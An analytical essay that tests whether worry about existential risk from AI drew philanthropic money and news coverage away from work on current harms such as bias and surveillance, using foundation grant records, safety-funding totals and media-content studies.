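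That is a drop of about a third from the 2023 round. It could be the delayed effect that Grunewald warned his data might miss. But much of it could soon disappear, because Ford's last grant to DAIR ended in September 2026 and a renewal of the same size would close most of the gap. Almost all of the drop occurred because MacArthur's 2023 award to DAIR covered nearly three years, and so did not need renewing in 2025, and because AI for the People received no new award.

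### Did the 2023 grants come after the surge?

A grant can show how a funder responded to the warnings of spring 2023 only if the funder decided on it afterwards. Ford approved its grants to the League and DAIR that August, within about three months of the extinction statement. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so Ford's staff had probably begun discussing these before the surge peaked. Still, Ford's leaders approved them after two months of front-page warnings about extinction.

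MacArthur gives only the year of its awards. Grunewald noticed that it had updated the relevant pages on 1 November 2023 and guessed that the awards dated from that autumn, but he acknowledged that they might have preceded the surge. According to Ford Foundation's *General support to improve and strengthen Black representation in artificial intelligence*, Ford added $200,000 to another grant, for the group Black in AI, in February 2023. Without the month, that increase would look like a response to events later that year.

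The awards made in 2025 and 2026 are better evidence, because they came after more than two years of argument about existential risk. Both foundations kept supporting the League and DAIR, which counts against the most alarming version of the distraction hypothesis, in which funders abandon work on current harms for existential risk. The awards don't show whether the two organisations would have received more without the surge, since grant databases don't record rejected proposals.

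### Less famous recipients

Buolamwini and Gebru are among the best-known critics of AI. Foundations like to back people whom legislators and journalists already recognise, and a decline in funding would probably affect such people last. A table covering only Buolamwini's and Gebru's organisations could therefore show growth while smaller groups lost money.

Grunewald's table also omits other donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) put DAIR's start-up funding at $3.7 million, from Ford, MacArthur, the Kapor Center, the Open Society Foundations and the Rockefeller Foundation. Ford and MacArthur gave $2 million of that, so the table leaves out nearly half. The League had raised at least $1.9 million by July 2023. The table also omits some of its later support, including $400,000 that the Heising-Simons Foundation awarded in 2023.

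Grants to lesser-known projects offer a partial check. The REAL ML network runs workshops for people researching the harms of machine learning. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for REAL ML workshop* records $50,000 for one year from October 2022, and its *Core support for REAL ML* records $100,000 for two years from September 2023, the same amount per year. The MacArthur Foundation gave the network $50,000 in 2022 and $300,000 over two years in 2023. MacArthur also paid $19,000 for a 2023 event on generative AI, a small example of the ChatGPT boom bringing money to people who study current harms.

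The Ford Foundation's support for another group, the Center on Resilience and Digital Justice (formerly the Center on Race and Digital Justice), has fallen from $300,000 to $200,000 a year. *Core support for the Center on Race and Digital Justice's work* lists $600,000 for the two years from October 2023, including a $200,000 increase approved in July 2024. Ford's next grant, for the two years from October 2025, is $400,000. MacArthur gave the centre $250,000 in 2025 and Humanity AI gave it $500,000 in 2026, so its total foundation support may still have grown.

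AI for the People has the weakest funding record of the three groups Grunewald cites. Its Ford grant ended in March 2023, and the MacArthur Foundation lists no grants to it after 2023. The foundations may have lost interest, or the group may have stopped applying or found other donors.

The available awards to two larger research institutes, Data & Society and the AI Now Institute, are too recent or isolated to compare funding before and after 2023. The Packard Foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute* records an award of $750,000 over three years, starting in 2023, for a programme on technology leadership in the public sector. Both institutes received substantial sums in the Humanity AI rounds described below. All of these funders are American. European donors, who work under different laws and closer to the European Union's AI Act, may have behaved differently.

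Tax filings are of limited use for measuring this funding. InfluenceWatch reports that revenue at Code for Science and Society, which sponsored both DAIR and the League in 2023, rose from $7.6 million in its 2022 accounts to $17.0 million in its 2023 accounts. But the organization also sponsored projects on climate-sensitive diseases and research software. American charities generally book a multi-year grant as revenue when the donor commits to it, so the increase could reflect a few large commitments in unrelated fields.

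### More than $200 million in 2023

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the British government's AI Safety Summit, ten philanthropies announced a joint initiative on AI. The Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* said they were "collectively contributing more than $200 million". Grunewald cited this figure as money they intended to give. Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* also reported that the coalition "will invest" the money, but added that members had already begun distributing grants.

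The MacArthur Foundation said in *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* that participants were "already investing more than $200 million", and Ford described the examples in its announcement as "ongoing work". The foundations gave no timeline, list of recipients or figure for their earlier spending. The $200 million may include some new money, but it may be mostly existing commitments, so it cannot count as evidence that funding rose.

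Not all of the money was for current harms either. One of the five aims was to use AI to improve people's lives, which included work on computer science education. Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* described steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms", so at least one member did not treat the two as competing priorities.

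The timing of the announcement complicates both sides' arguments. Critics cite the summit as a case of existential risk taking over the agenda, yet foundations concerned with current harms used it to announce their largest joint effort so far. If the summit prompted them to spend more, attention to existential risk helped increase funding for work on current harms. If they only repackaged existing grants, the summit brought them publicity but no additional money.

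### Humanity AI's $500 million

Two years later, six of those ten funders joined a larger coalition: Ford, MacArthur, Kapor, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (14 October 2025) announced the coalition's five-year programme. The Democracy Fund, Heising-Simons, the Open Society Foundations and the Wallace Global Fund did not join. New members included Lumina, Siegel, and two foundations known for supporting the arts and humanities, Mellon and Doris Duke.

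Five hundred million dollars over five years is $100 million a year, or an average of $10 million for each of the ten members. The larger members can easily afford that. Ford's endowment is $16 billion, and American law requires private foundations to distribute about 5 per cent of their assets annually, or some $800 million for Ford. Ford's spending on AI harms is limited by how highly its trustees rank the subject against everything else it funds.

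The members promised "new investments", but new grants are not necessarily additional money. The MacArthur Foundation said the funders would make aligned grants from their own portfolios, alongside a pooled fund that starts awarding money in 2026. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025), each member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Mellon, for example, could meet that requirement by funding a museum project on AI and creativity that it would have supported anyway. Outsiders can't work out how much of the $500 million is additional without knowing what each foundation previously spent on these subjects.

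Some of the aligned grants are public. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists eight. AI Now received $2 million for its work on AI and national security. Data & Society received $500,000, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group received $500,000 for AI infrastructure for civil society. The Pulitzer Center received $1 million for journalism that holds AI companies and users to account, and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth received $1 million to measure AI's effect on the economy and workers. The remaining $5 million went to the Brookings Institution, the London School of Economics and New America for broader policy work, including a series of dialogues on AI and geopolitics. On a generous reading, half of the money supports work on current harms.

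### The $18 million announcement

In May 2026 the pooled fund made its first awards. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $8 million for 12 organisations and $10 million for an open call that would follow in the summer. The MacArthur Foundation described the whole $18 million as new grants, although in May no one had yet received any of the open-call money.

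Humanity AI (2026) opened the $10 million call on 10 September. This is the same money announced in May, so adding the two announcements together would count it twice. By September the programme was nearly a year old, and the traceable awards were $8 million from the pooled fund and $10 million from MacArthur's own portfolio. These also happen to total $18 million, or 3.6 per cent of the original pledge. This is a minimum, since other members have probably made aligned grants too. At least one recipient, the Partnership on AI (2026), reported receiving its $500,000 on 12 May.

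How much of the $8 million goes to current harms depends on where one draws the line:

| Recipients and purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI Now, DAIR, Center for Democracy and Technology, Center on Resilience and Digital Justice, TechEquity: accountability and civil rights | $2.5M |
| Pulitzer Center, Partnership on AI: reporting on AI and developing standards for it | $1.0M |
| AI Civics, led by Data & Society: public discussions of AI, held in libraries | $3.0M |
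| Student Defense, Kinfolk Tech, Council on Foreign Relations: higher education, art and memory, foreign policy | $1.5M |

On a strict count, grants for work on current harms come to $2.5 million, or 31 per cent of the total. Counting everything except the last row gives $6.5 million, or 81 per cent. AI Civics accounts for most of the difference. It aims to give communities a say in how AI is built and used, which might help them resist a biased benefits system but might equally lead only to a general discussion of chatbots.

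Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) is further from the traditional subjects of AI ethics. It limits applications to education, labour and the economy, and the humanities, arts and culture. Projects on job loss plainly qualify, as do projects to protect artists from having their work taken. The call does not list democracy or security. The coalition included automated decisions about credit and lending under security when it launched, so a group fighting biased loan software would now have to present its work as a project about jobs or the economy.

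Grants for work on discrimination may be displaced by grants that have nothing to do with extinction risk. As AI has spread through daily life, "AI for the public good" has come to include teachers, musicians and museums, and groups that work on discrimination have to share the money with them.

Some even larger announcements don't belong in the count because they mainly pay people to use AI. In *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023), the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation announced support for 148 organisations, many of them building AI tools for social or environmental purposes. The foundation gave its 2025 total as $75.8 million. If these sums were counted as current-harms funding, they would far outweigh every grant described above and create an apparent rise of 14 per cent that had little to do with bias, fraud or surveillance.

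### Federal research cuts in 2025

The clearest cut in funding for research related to current harms came from the American government. On 18 April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's university research in computing and social science, announced that it had ended grants that did not fit its priorities, including some on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. It ended more than a thousand grants that spring, and a federal judge later ordered it to restore some of those held by the University of California.

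Only some of this money was for work on AI. A study of bias in hiring software and a scheme to recruit more women into physics could both fall under the first heading, and one can seldom tell from a project title how much of the work concerned AI. The loss was also smaller than the face value of the grants, because universities had already spent part of the money.

The apparent cause was the Trump administration's hostility to diversity programmes and to research it associated with censorship, part of a wider change in federal policy that year. Officials did not say they were moving the money to existential risk. Someone who saw only that total funding for research on algorithmic bias fell after 2023 could easily mistake the decline for crowding-out.

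The cuts also make foundation records from 2025 onwards harder to interpret. Researchers who lost federal money had reason to turn to private donors. A foundation might have raised its spending on AI bias to fill the gap, or reduced it to rescue public-health projects that had lost even more. Either response would change the totals for current harms for reasons unrelated to existential risk.

### Organisations under strain

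The Stanford Internet Observatory shrank sharply in 2024. It studied online abuse and election rumours, and one of its researchers had found child sexual abuse images in a dataset used to train image generators. The group had faced lawsuits and a congressional investigation by people who accused it of helping to suppress conservative speech. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the group because of outside pressure, but said its founding grants were running out. Neither explanation involves existential risk.

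AI Now asked publicly for more support soon after the first surge. Sarah Myers West, then its managing director, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy in July 2023 that it was "key to have funders step in" for organisations on the front lines, because the technology industry dominated AI development and research. In the same article, Anamitra Deb of the Omidyar Network called philanthropy "a drop in the bucket" beside the technology platforms and AI companies. Both were describing a shortage of money, but they were comparing themselves with the industry rather than with existential-risk groups. The complaint that existential risk is drawing funders away would be much stronger if a researcher on current harms could name a grant that went to existential-risk work instead.

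## Spending on existential risk and whether the two share donors

Most philanthropic money for reducing existential risk from AI comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give it through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Its AI grants came to about $46 million in 2023, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The known grants for current harms are far smaller and come from almost entirely different donors, so growth in existential-risk funding is poor evidence that work on current harms lost money.

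### Yearly spending

Until recently the second-largest funder was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

| Year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | SFF (AI only) | Other funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | $40–50M a year on average | At most $23M over 2019–2022 | FTX Future Fund: $20–32M in 2022 |
| 2023 | $46M | $30M | Long-Term Future Fund: $4M |
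| 2024 | $64M in published grants, $168M on its own count | $13M | Long-Term Future Fund: $4M |
| 2025 | $351M on its own count | $29M | Longview: $60M; Macroscopic: $30M |
| 2026 (expected) | Over $1B | $30M, all causes | Longview: $350M; OpenAI Foundation: $250M; Macroscopic: $100M |

The 2023 figures and the lower 2024 figure for Open Philanthropy come from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which compiles grant records and was last updated in January 2025. The average in the first row is based on *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, in which Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's AI grants at $330 million by 2023. The grant programme began in 2016.

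Open Philanthropy therefore spent about as much on AI in 2023, the year of the extinction statement, as it had averaged before. The steep growth came only after Grunewald gathered his data, so he could not have seen its effects.

The collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, interrupted the growth. Its Future Fund opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when FTX went bankrupt. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives two figures for the fund's AI safety grants, $20 million up to June and $32 million up to August. It leaves out later grants because recipients had to return many of them. Campos and Schiff see the episode as a warning against relying on a few rich donors. It is less useful for testing whether the two concerns draw on the same money, because the bankruptcy left the fund with nothing to redirect to current harms.

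New donors account for much of the growth expected in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven funders whose giving adds up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of the entries are guesses. The 2026 figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. The figure for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is an estimate based on $130 million in grants so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. The totals also include some money twice, because the listed funders make grants to one another.

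Coefficient's own figures are commitments, which can cover several years of work. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Recent awards include $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on making AI systems do what people intend, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years. That is about $35 million a year for Redwood and $23 million a year for Epoch, so total spending in 2026 will be well below total commitments.

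### Why the totals disagree

Estimates for 2024 range from $111 million to more than $450 million. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates $111.2 million for the whole field. It counts research on risks from advanced AI and explicitly excludes fairness, privacy, disinformation and the effects on jobs. Some of the total is not philanthropy, including $10 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and $9.9 million that OpenAI gave to outside researchers.

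Yet Coefficient says it committed $168 million that year by itself. Unpublished grants probably explain part of the gap. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* warned that Coefficient's public database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks.

The category has also widened. According to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, the programme of that name had given more than $450 million by early 2025, up from $330 million by 2023. The difference of about $120 million is less than Coefficient now reports for 2024 alone. Coefficient's newer count covers technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and recruiting people), and some of this work probably fell under other headings before.

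Coefficient's figures show that spending doubled from 2024 to 2025. Using the published grants for 2024 and Coefficient's count for 2025 would make it appear to have risen more than fivefold.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) implies the highest estimate, $450–750 million in 2024. It put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. Coefficient gave no breakdown, and the estimate is hard to reconcile with the essay's description of AI safety funding as concentrated at Coefficient, whose $168 million would be 22–37 per cent of that total.

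SFF recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025. Groups that work mainly on AI account for $28 million of that, and including those that do some AI work brings the figure to almost $31 million. The midpoint is $29 million, or 86 per cent of the total.

Forecasts have been even less reliable than counts. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fitted a straight line to 107 grants and predicted $105 million for 2025, in 2020 dollars. Coefficient committed more than twice that, even after adjusting for inflation. Estimates of what current harms would otherwise have received could be just as inaccurate if they extend an old trend.

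Pledges are unreliable too. Campos and Schiff write that Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and others gave $1 billion to found OpenAI in 2015. But OpenAI received about $137 million in donations in its first four years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025).

### Two sets of donors

The two fields had different donors long before ChatGPT. Campos and Schiff trace work on existential risk to futurist and philosophical circles around 2000, and later to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to direct charity. Its early backers included Thiel and Musk, who gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. AI ethics grew out of older work on the ethics of engineering and computing. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that by 2017 an AI ethics initiative at MIT and Harvard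 had raised $26 million from the Omidyar Network, the Knight and Hewlett foundations, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

The separation has mostly lasted. None of the ten members of Humanity AI, the coalition that promised $500 million in 2025, appears among the eleven funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. But a list of the largest funders can miss smaller overlaps, and there are a few:

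| Funder | Existential risk | Current harms |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Its stated AI priority | Only where the work overlaps |
| SFF | Most of its grants | Possibly one university laboratory |
| Longview, Macroscopic, Long-Term Future Fund | Yes | None known |
| OpenAI Foundation | Safety of AI models | AI's effects on young people and the economy |
| Omidyar Network | Some overlapping work | Yes |
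| Ford, MacArthur | None known | Yes |
| NSF | A research programme on safety | Research on bias and misinformation, until the 2025 cuts |

The clearest overlap among private donors is EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that both Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network support. It studies how AI systems reach decisions, maintains widely used training datasets and advises on safety and transparency, so its work could serve either concern. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts its annual budget at under $3 million. Even if all of that came from Omidyar and would otherwise have gone to civil-rights groups, those groups would lose less than $3 million a year. Omidyar has also bought a stake in Anthropic to hold the company to its ethical commitments, but that is an investment, not a grant to either field.

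The SFF example is weaker. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project*, a page on a site that collects grant records, lists $170,000 from SFF in 2025 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University. "Responsible AI" usually means work on fairness and similar problems, though the entry does not describe the project. Tallinn's priorities also include liability laws and labelling requirements, which could both help people harmed by deepfakes.

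Coefficient explains its choice by the size of the possible harm. Berger and Oehlsen say in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the grantmaker began work on AI in 2015 and has always concentrated on the highest-stakes risks, such as catastrophic misuse and loss of control. They also argue that companies have little commercial incentive to invest in preventing such disasters. If this history is accurate, Coefficient never had a large programme on current harms to take money from.

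If AI safety took money from anything, it was most likely from other causes that the same donors support, such as pandemic prevention and global health. A quick analysis in the comments on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* found that Open Philanthropy's AI grants had grown while its grants for pandemics and similar dangers had stayed about level. The analyst concluded that the AI money was either additional or came from less closely related causes, such as global health. Another reader objected that well-known groups working on other catastrophes had shrunk, including Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Coefficient now says it is also giving significantly more to global health and farm animal welfare.

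No foundation appears to have announced that it was closing a programme on current harms to pay for work on existential risk, or the reverse. Campos and Schiff say that competition for public attention and funding has caused resentment between the two communities, but neither of their two examples involves a grant. In one, researchers on current harms blamed Hinton for not protesting when Google dismissed Gebru. In the other, Gebru and others criticised the call for a pause for emphasising extinction.

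### Staff, new donors and government money

Separate donors mean that no foundation is moving money from one concern to the other, but work on current harms could still lose money or people indirectly. The sums are now so unequal that even a small effect would matter. Coefficient's commitments are set to rise by more than $830 million between 2024 and 2026. If work on current harms lost one cent for each extra dollar, it would lose about $8 million, roughly what Humanity AI's pooled fund awarded in its first round.

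The two fields may compete for staff. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries "to compete for top talent" and says there are more promising projects than people to carry them out. An engineer who can test a language model for deception could also test one for racial bias, and Redwood can now offer that engineer far more than DAIR can. Much work on current harms depends on lawyers and community organisers, who have less reason to move to work on existential risk.

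Existential-risk charities may not be the most important rivals even in hiring engineers. EleutherAI's director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that staff had tripled or quadrupled their pay by leaving for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Existential-risk grants also increase the supply of researchers. According to Coefficient Giving, one training charity it funds had enrolled more than 4,500 people in its courses by October 2025. Some of them might otherwise have studied algorithmic bias, and others might never have worked on AI's dangers at all. Records of researchers' job changes could show which is more common, but nobody seems to have compiled them.

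Donors who have not yet chosen a cause are probably the most important route for any crowding out. Coefficient Giving invites anyone able to give at least $250,000 a year to AI safety to ask for advice. By late 2025 it was advising more than 20 such donors, recommending grants and introducing them to experts. In 2025 it also more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200 million across all its causes. It is now preparing for what it calls a potential wave of new philanthropic funding.

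Coefficient Giving explains that many of its grantees want only a minority of their income from a single source, so each dollar from a new donor can also allow Good Ventures to give about one more. That makes AI safety more attractive to donors who want their gifts to bring in other money. A new donor who has never heard of the Algorithmic Justice League could easily choose existential risk without comparing it with work on current harms.

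But this counts as crowding-out only if the new donors would otherwise have funded work on current harms. Some might have. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, already lists AI's effects on young people and the economy among its interests. Others would probably have given to medical research or kept the money. Campos and Schiff point out that people trying to prevent extreme risks and people building AI move in closely connected social circles. Donors from those circles may be more willing to fund research on future systems than campaigns against products made by people they know.

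Government money is more clearly shared, because one agency can fund both subjects from one budget. The NSF announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The other $15 million was public money that the agency could have spent on studies of bias. At $7.5 million a year, it was less than 1 per cent of the NSF's $1 billion budget for computer science, so fairness research may not have lost anything noticeable. Open Philanthropy's gift may have influenced what the agency chose to fund, but the NSF might have created the programme without it.

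Donors who influence legislation can affect current harms without diverting any money. Berger and Oehlsen write that they often find "proposed regulation targeting smaller-scale harms" too restrictive and are sceptical of rules that would not reduce the worst risks. A well-funded group that shares this view might weaken a bill on biased hiring software even if Ford and MacArthur keep funding the bill's supporters.

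### Comparing the totals

No one has compiled a total for current harms on the same basis as the totals for existential risk. The ratio between them depends almost entirely on what one counts:

| What is counted | Existential risk | Current harms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards in 2023 | $80M from three funders | $4.5M from Ford and MacArthur to three groups | 18 to 1 |
| The same, with the ten foundations' 2023 announcement | $80M | $200M | 1 to 2.5 |
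| The same, with company safety teams and a British taskforce | $236M | $200M | 1.2 to 1 |
| Amounts promised or expected for 2026 | $1B from Coefficient | $100M from Humanity AI | 10 to 1 |

The comparison in each row is uneven. The $4.5 million covers only three organisations, so the true ratio of awards in 2023 was lower than 18 to 1. The $200 million probably covered mostly existing work, and Humanity AI's $100 million a year will also pay for projects in education and the arts.

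The row with companies and government is the most misleading. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimated that safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture cost about $32 million a year (range $19–54 million). It multiplied the number of staff by their average wage and doubled the result to cover other expenses. The British government announced £100 million, or about $124 million, for its taskforce in April 2023, but did not make clear how many years the money would cover. If these sums count towards existential risk, then companies' spending on privacy and fraud prevention and the budgets of data-protection regulators should count towards current harms. Adding those could easily put spending on current harms far ahead.

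It is fairer to compare individual awards from a leading funder in each field to a well-known research group. Coefficient's grant to Redwood is worth about $35 million a year and Ford's latest grant to DAIR about $0.7 million, a ratio of roughly 50 to 1. The expensive computing that Redwood's experiments need accounts for some of the difference. The rest reflects how much more the richest donor in one field is willing to spend, and it would be the same whether or not DAIR could ever have received Redwood's money.

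### Whether one kind of money attracted the other

Existential-risk spending might even have helped work on current harms, by prompting other foundations to respond. Humanity AI is the obvious candidate, since its members made their pledge while Coefficient's AI grants were growing fast. The coalition launched in October 2025, only twelve days after Coefficient published its appeal for more funders. Ten foundations could not have organised a joint programme in that time, but they could have been reacting to the earlier growth in Coefficient's grants.

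The reasons given for the coalition suggest otherwise. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported its launch as an attempt to curb the influence of AI developers. Mike Kubzansky, head of the Omidyar Network, a founding member, had made a similar case to the Chronicle that February. He wanted philanthropy to pay for the "seat belts and catalytic converters" of AI, such as tools for detecting deepfakes and auditing models, as a counterweight to commercial interests. He was responding to companies' heavy spending on AI, which would have needed a counterweight even if Moskovitz had never funded AI safety.

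Kubzansky speaks for only one of the ten members, and the others may have had additional reasons. Critics also see the companies and the existential-risk donors as closely linked, so a foundation that wanted to limit the companies' influence might have had those donors partly in mind. But on the public evidence, growing alarm about the industry explains Humanity AI better than rivalry with existential-risk funders does.

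## News coverage of current harms and existential risk

Existential risk has been a minority subject even in news about AI's dangers, at least up to 2024. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, found it in about 7 per cent of the articles that reported harm from AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Economic risks such as job loss appeared in 25 per cent and discrimination in 13 per cent. Other research shows that coverage of AI's dangers grew severalfold after the release of ChatGPT, partly because of stories about fraud and abuse. Few of the studies can help establish whether current harms would have received more coverage without the warnings about existential risk.

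### How researchers count coverage

Researchers measure news coverage by searching a set of outlets and dates for terms such as "AI" or "chatbot" and sorting the results into categories. These searches return many articles that mention AI only in passing. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 318 articles in the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers, but only 74 were really about AI. Searches can also miss relevant articles behind paywalls, because software often cannot copy their text. Large samples therefore lean towards free websites, and some leave out newspapers that legislators and foundation staff are likely to read.

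People can judge an article's main argument, but a small team can read only a few hundred articles. A language model can classify tens of thousands, but it may repeat the same mistake throughout. Bruinsma and colleagues briefly tried using a language model and found that it classified risks unreliably, so they coded everything by hand.

The rules for sorting articles matter as much as who applies them. If each article gets only one label, a story about both deepfakes and extinction has to count for one or the other. Some researchers avoid this by allowing several labels, and others by adding a mixed category. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an earlier study that divided AI news into four narratives: existential risk, immediate societal risks, "balanced risks", and effective accelerationism, the view that companies should build AI as fast as they can.

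The 7 per cent above is a share of only those articles that report some harm. Existential risk accounts for less than 3 per cent of all the AI articles whose text Allaham and colleagues could read.

### Existential risk in 27 countries

Allaham and colleagues searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, using 41 terms and found 1.2 million English-language articles. They kept only those from national news outlets with a known political leaning, and were able to copy about a quarter of these, or 42,853 articles. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, found negative effects of AI in 16,312 of them and sorted those effects into categories.

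| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job loss, election deepfakes |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance, damage to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse images, hate speech |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

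One article can report several harms, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent, and one category's share can rise without another's falling.

About 1,180 articles raised existential risk, about 2,120 raised discrimination, and about 26,500 reported no harm. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" of AI. Editors who needed space for a story about extinction could therefore have dropped many AI stories that had nothing to do with bias or surveillance. Nobody knows which stories they did drop, but the number of these other stories weakens the assumption that coverage of existential risk must have displaced coverage of current harms.

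Existential risk ranks fifth of six categories, but Allaham and colleagues began with twelve. Two of the researchers hand-coded 1,060 summaries of harms and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4o did much worse on the same summaries, with an average score of 0.60 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The researchers kept only the six categories in which GPT-4o caught at least 70 per cent of the cases the human coders had identified. The discarded categories include concentration of power and failures of governance, so the ranking of all twelve is unknown.

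These errors are probably too small to reverse the main result. Even if the model had missed 30 per cent of the articles on existential risk and wrongly included none, their true share would be about 10 per cent, still below the share for discrimination.

Existential risk appeared in 9.0 per cent of articles from Europe and the Middle East and 6.7 per cent of those from North America, and was rarest in articles from Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it in 9.1 per cent of their articles, compared with 6.8 per cent for left-leaning outlets. The share was 23.1 per cent among right-leaning outlets in Australia and its region, but the sample contains very few such outlets.

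The most serious limitation of the study as a test of the distraction hypothesis is that Allaham and colleagues pooled all 34 months. An average over that long can hide a short period of intense coverage. If half the articles on existential risk appeared between March and June 2023, when crowding-out was most likely, and the sample contains 2,000 articles on harm from those four months, existential risk would have appeared in about 30 per cent of those 2,000. Monthly figures would show whether there was such a peak.

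### The same news in different categories

A second paper by the same researchers shows how much the results depend on the categories used. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used the same database, period and language model for six countries, but took their categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o agreed with human coders far better than in the first paper, scoring 0.90 on a test of 300 summaries. The final sample had 12,385 articles from 105 outlets.

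| | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles reporting harm | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37% | 37% | 29% | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31% | 38% | 35% | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20% | 21% | 16% | 20% | 26% | 24% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 20% | 19% | 15% | 14% | 21% | 18% |
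| Misinformation | 20% | 18% | 16% | 22% | 15% | 19% |
| Privacy and security | 14% | 15% | 16% | 17% | 19% | 15% |
| Human-computer interaction | 9% | 11% | 8% | 9% | 6% | 8% |

None of the seven categories is for existential risk. System safety includes extinction by a system that pursues its own goals, but also unreliable products, decisions that nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems. Its 20 per cent share in the United States therefore covers more than existential risk, and is about three times the 6.7 per cent that the 27-country study found for existential risk in North America. Weapons capable of mass harm, which are also part of existential risk, fall under malicious misuse, along with email scams.

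Right-leaning and left-leaning American outlets often cover different harms under the category of discrimination or toxic content. The category appeared in 36 per cent of right-leaning articles and 25 per cent of left-leaning ones. But right-leaning outlets often reported on discrimination against conservatives, or on Google's Gemini depicting America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial-recognition match. Coverage of "discrimination" could therefore rise steeply without any increase in coverage of the harms that Buolamwini and Gebru study.

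System safety has the same problem. Left-leaning outlets' coverage of it tended to be about systems that lacked competence or had weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on catastrophe and loss of control. Right-leaning outlets also gave more attention to malicious use (43 per cent of their articles) and less to socioeconomic and environmental harm (26 per cent). Centre-right outlets, which include Forbes and Fortune, gave socioeconomic and environmental harm the most attention of any group, at 40 per cent.

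This study is also a snapshot, and its sample must overlap heavily with that of the 27-country study. The two papers are better read as two classifications of much the same news than as independent findings.

### Before ChatGPT

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) provides a baseline for judging what the surge of 2023 changed in the news. It covers 208 articles about AI from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained graduate students coded the articles by hand, with high agreement.

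The most common complaint, found in 53 per cent of articles, was that AI did not work very well. Bias, marginalisation and inequality appeared in 25 per cent, surveillance or privacy in 20 per cent, and deepfakes or fake news in 9 per cent. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. A category for unforeseen risks or a "run-away train", which may include some fears about loss of control, covered 9 per cent. Mass unemployment, now a common topic in AI news, appeared in only five articles.

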